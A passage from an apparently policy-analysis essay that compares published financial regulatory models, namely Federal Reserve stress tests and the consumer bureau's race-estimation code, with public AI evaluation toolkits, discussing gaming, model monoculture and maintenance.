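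Both sides can use this example. Barr thinks banks will find more such tricks if they know every equation. But partial secrecy didn't prevent this one, and supervisors eventually dealt with it, which supports the House committee's claim that the Fed has other ways to stop gaming. The example comes from Barr himself, who didn't name the banks or say how many did it.

Full publication would make it easier for a bank to game the test by buying assets that it knows the regulator has overrated, as in Leitner and Williams's model. If the Fed expects a type of loan to lose 3% in a recession and the bank expects 8%, the bank can charge borrowers enough interest to reflect an 8% loss while holding capital for a 3% loss. This breaks no rule, and the bank doesn't have to hide anything, whereas the vendors of medical software allegedly did. It is more like an AI developer concentrating on the risks that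 an official test covers.

Neither side has estimated how much gaming will increase. Barr complains that the Fed admitted in its proposal that there would be an increase but did not try to estimate its size. He calculates that changes the Fed proposed to three groups of models would have raised banks' projected capital by about $115 billion in the 2024 or 2025 test. That increase comes from changing the models, which the Fed could have done in secret, rather than from gaming, and the Fed expected changes to its revenue models to offset most of it.

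The 2026 stress tests provide more evidence about rigidity. *Supervisory Stress Test Methodology* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve generally reused its 2025 models in 2026 while it reviewed public comments. *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests* reports that the Fed also kept banks' existing capital buffers until 2027, when new ones may use models that reflect the comments. Normally, the Fed would have set new buffers from the 2026 results. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, Barr (2026) wrote that the stagnation he had predicted was "occurring today".

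Publication did delay an update, but one delay during the first round of comments is weak evidence of a permanent problem. The Fed had to collect comments on 21 models at once, and in future it will need them only for the models it changes. The Bank Policy Institute argues that a regulator can consult the public and still keep its tests up to date. Stronger evidence of a problem would be a new kind of loan that grows quickly for several years while the models stay the same. The Fed acknowledges that consultation could push it towards simpler, more familiar and less controversial models.

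Barr would prefer to separate the stress test from capital requirements and set the requirements by a general rule. Banks would then gain much less by gaming the test, and the Fed could change its models quickly and try several scenarios. He admits the requirements would suit each bank less well. According to Banking Dive, the Bank Policy Institute replied that this would abandon the move towards transparency.

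Barr's proposal is a useful argument against setting a pass mark for AI products on a toolkit's tests. Governments could instead use the scores to learn which risks are common, and impose legal duties separately. But a single legal duty might suit different AI products as poorly as a single pass mark.

### Whether banks became more alike

Barr and the Fed both warn of a model monoculture, but neither gives evidence that banks' own models have converged. No public study seems to have compared these models over time, which would be hard because banks keep them private. The fear is still reasonable, because Leitner and Williams's model also predicts that disclosure can discourage banks' own research.

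*Stress Testing Effects on Portfolio Similarities Among Large US Banks* (Bräuning and Fillat, 2019), which the Fed's proposal cites, provides some evidence from the largest American banks' loan records that tested banks' portfolios became more similar after annual testing began in 2011. Banks that did badly in a test tended to make their portfolios more like those of banks that did well. Each bank also became more diversified, which makes it less likely to fail on its own, but similar banks are more likely to get into trouble together.

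The full models were secret throughout this period, but banks could see one another's results and copy the banks that did well. The study is therefore evidence that an official test with serious consequences can make firms more alike, but not that publishing the test's code does. It also cannot separate the test's effect from other changes after the financial crisis, such as new rules and falling demand for certain loans, which might have made banks more similar.

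The Fed's programme works against a monoculture by also requiring the largest banks to run stress tests with their own models. Until 2020, the Fed could block a bank's dividends because its planning was poor, even if the bank had enough capital. Barr credits stress testing with helping banks to measure and manage their risks better, and with helping large banks raise their capital ratios from roughly 5% to at least 12%. Other rules also changed after the crisis, so the tests' share of the improvement is uncertain. But the improvement came from a system in which the Fed judged banks' own testing as well as running an official test.

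### Published code for estimating race

The closest financial equivalent of an AI toolkit is the code that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used to estimate a borrower's race from their surname and address, which it published in 2014. It is much smaller than a stress test. American lenders must not discriminate by race, but for most loans other than mortgages they are not allowed to ask applicants their race. Without that information, neither a lender nor a regulator can calculate the fairness measures in a toolkit like Veritas. *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity*, published with the code, explains how the estimates are made.

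The method is called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. It combines census figures on how common a surname is in each racial group with figures on where members of each group live. The probability that a person with surname s who lives in area g belongs to group r is

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)

where the sum covers every group r′. Suppose there are only two groups, and 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white. If 0.03% of all Black Americans and 0.01% of all white Americans live in the borrower's area, the two products are 0.012 and 0.006, and the borrower has a 67% chance of being Black.

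An analyst can use that probability directly, counting the borrower as two-thirds Black and one-third white. Or the analyst can set a cut-off, such as 80%, and ignore anyone below it. The second approach is easier to explain but misses many people. In 2014 the consultancy Charles River Associates tested the method on mortgage data, where borrowers' race is known, and found that an 80% cut-off identified fewer than a quarter of Black borrowers. The study was commissioned by a trade group for car lenders, which had an interest in the result, but a low figure is unsurprising because Black and white Americans share many surnames.

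Leaving people out distorts the results more when those who remain are not typical. Suppose a lender approves 75% of white applicants. Of 100 Black applicants, 25 live in mostly Black areas, and the lender approves 50% of them. It approves 70% of the other 75. The true approval rate for Black applicants is 65%, ten points below the white rate. If only the 25 in mostly Black areas meet the cut-off, the gap appears to be 25 points.

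*Fairness Under Unawareness*, a 2019 study by Chen, Kallus and colleagues, found this kind of error when estimating race from location in mortgage data. Cut-offs generally exaggerated the differences between groups, by amounts that varied heavily with the cut-off chosen, while using the probabilities directly tended to understate them. Two lenders could therefore run the same code on the same customers and disagree about whether they had a problem, if they handled the probabilities differently.

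The bureau did not require lenders to use its code, but a lender that ran the same calculation could see roughly what an examiner would see. Lenders had reason to check, because regulators had relied on this method in a 2013 case against the car lender Ally, which agreed to pay $98 million. The law firm Relman Colfax also used the method when it monitored the fairness of lending models at Upstart, an online lender that uses AI. There appears to be no public count of how many lenders use the code or how many had no fair-lending tests before it came out.

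The method probably raised the baseline quality of testing by letting some lenders run tests they otherwise could not have run. It also gave lenders and regulators a shared source of error, because it may exaggerate gaps at several lenders for the same reason.

The code's future depends more on law than on its accuracy. Congress overturned the bureau's guidance on car loans in 2018 but didn't ban the method. In November 2025 the bureau proposed to stop treating a lending policy as discrimination just because it affects one group more than another. If that change takes effect, lenders would have much less reason to look for gaps between groups, although state regulators could still bring cases under their own laws. Free code may therefore do little to raise the baseline quality of testing once firms no longer expect anyone to ask about the results.

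### How far the comparison with AI toolkits goes

| | Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac test | Federal Reserve test | Race-estimation code | Most AI toolkits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who uses it | Regulator | Regulator | Regulators and lenders | Anyone |
| Is it compulsory? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Possible result of a bad score | Higher capital requirement | Higher capital requirement | Investigation | Nothing, unless the firm acts |
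| Is the method public? | Yes | Yes, after years of partial secrecy | Yes | Yes |

Like the models in all three financial cases, AI toolkits are official methods that outsiders can read. A regulator can't take back a published method, as Barr pointed out about the Fed's models. It can only replace the method with a new one, which requires money and staff for as long as firms rely on it. OFHEO's model gave false reassurance for years because it was no longer updated as mortgages changed. An unmaintained AI toolkit could mislead a firm in the same way.

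The comparison is weakest on incentives. A large bank can save billions of dollars by improving its stress test result, and it can't refuse to take the test. Warnings about banks gaming public models are therefore weak evidence about optional toolkits that firms use privately.

The Fed runs its own stress test models on data that banks must supply, so a bank can change its assets but not the Fed's settings. A firm that runs an AI toolkit itself also controls the settings, so its score is easier to manipulate than a bank's stress test result.

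The financial record also provides almost no evidence about the weakest testers, because the Fed's test covers only banks with at least $100 billion in assets, all of which employ risk specialists.

The makers of AI toolkits have one clear advantage over financial regulators. The UK AI Security Institute can correct Inspect within days without consulting the public first. It would lose that advantage if a law or contract named a particular version, because firms would have to keep using that version until the law or contract changed.
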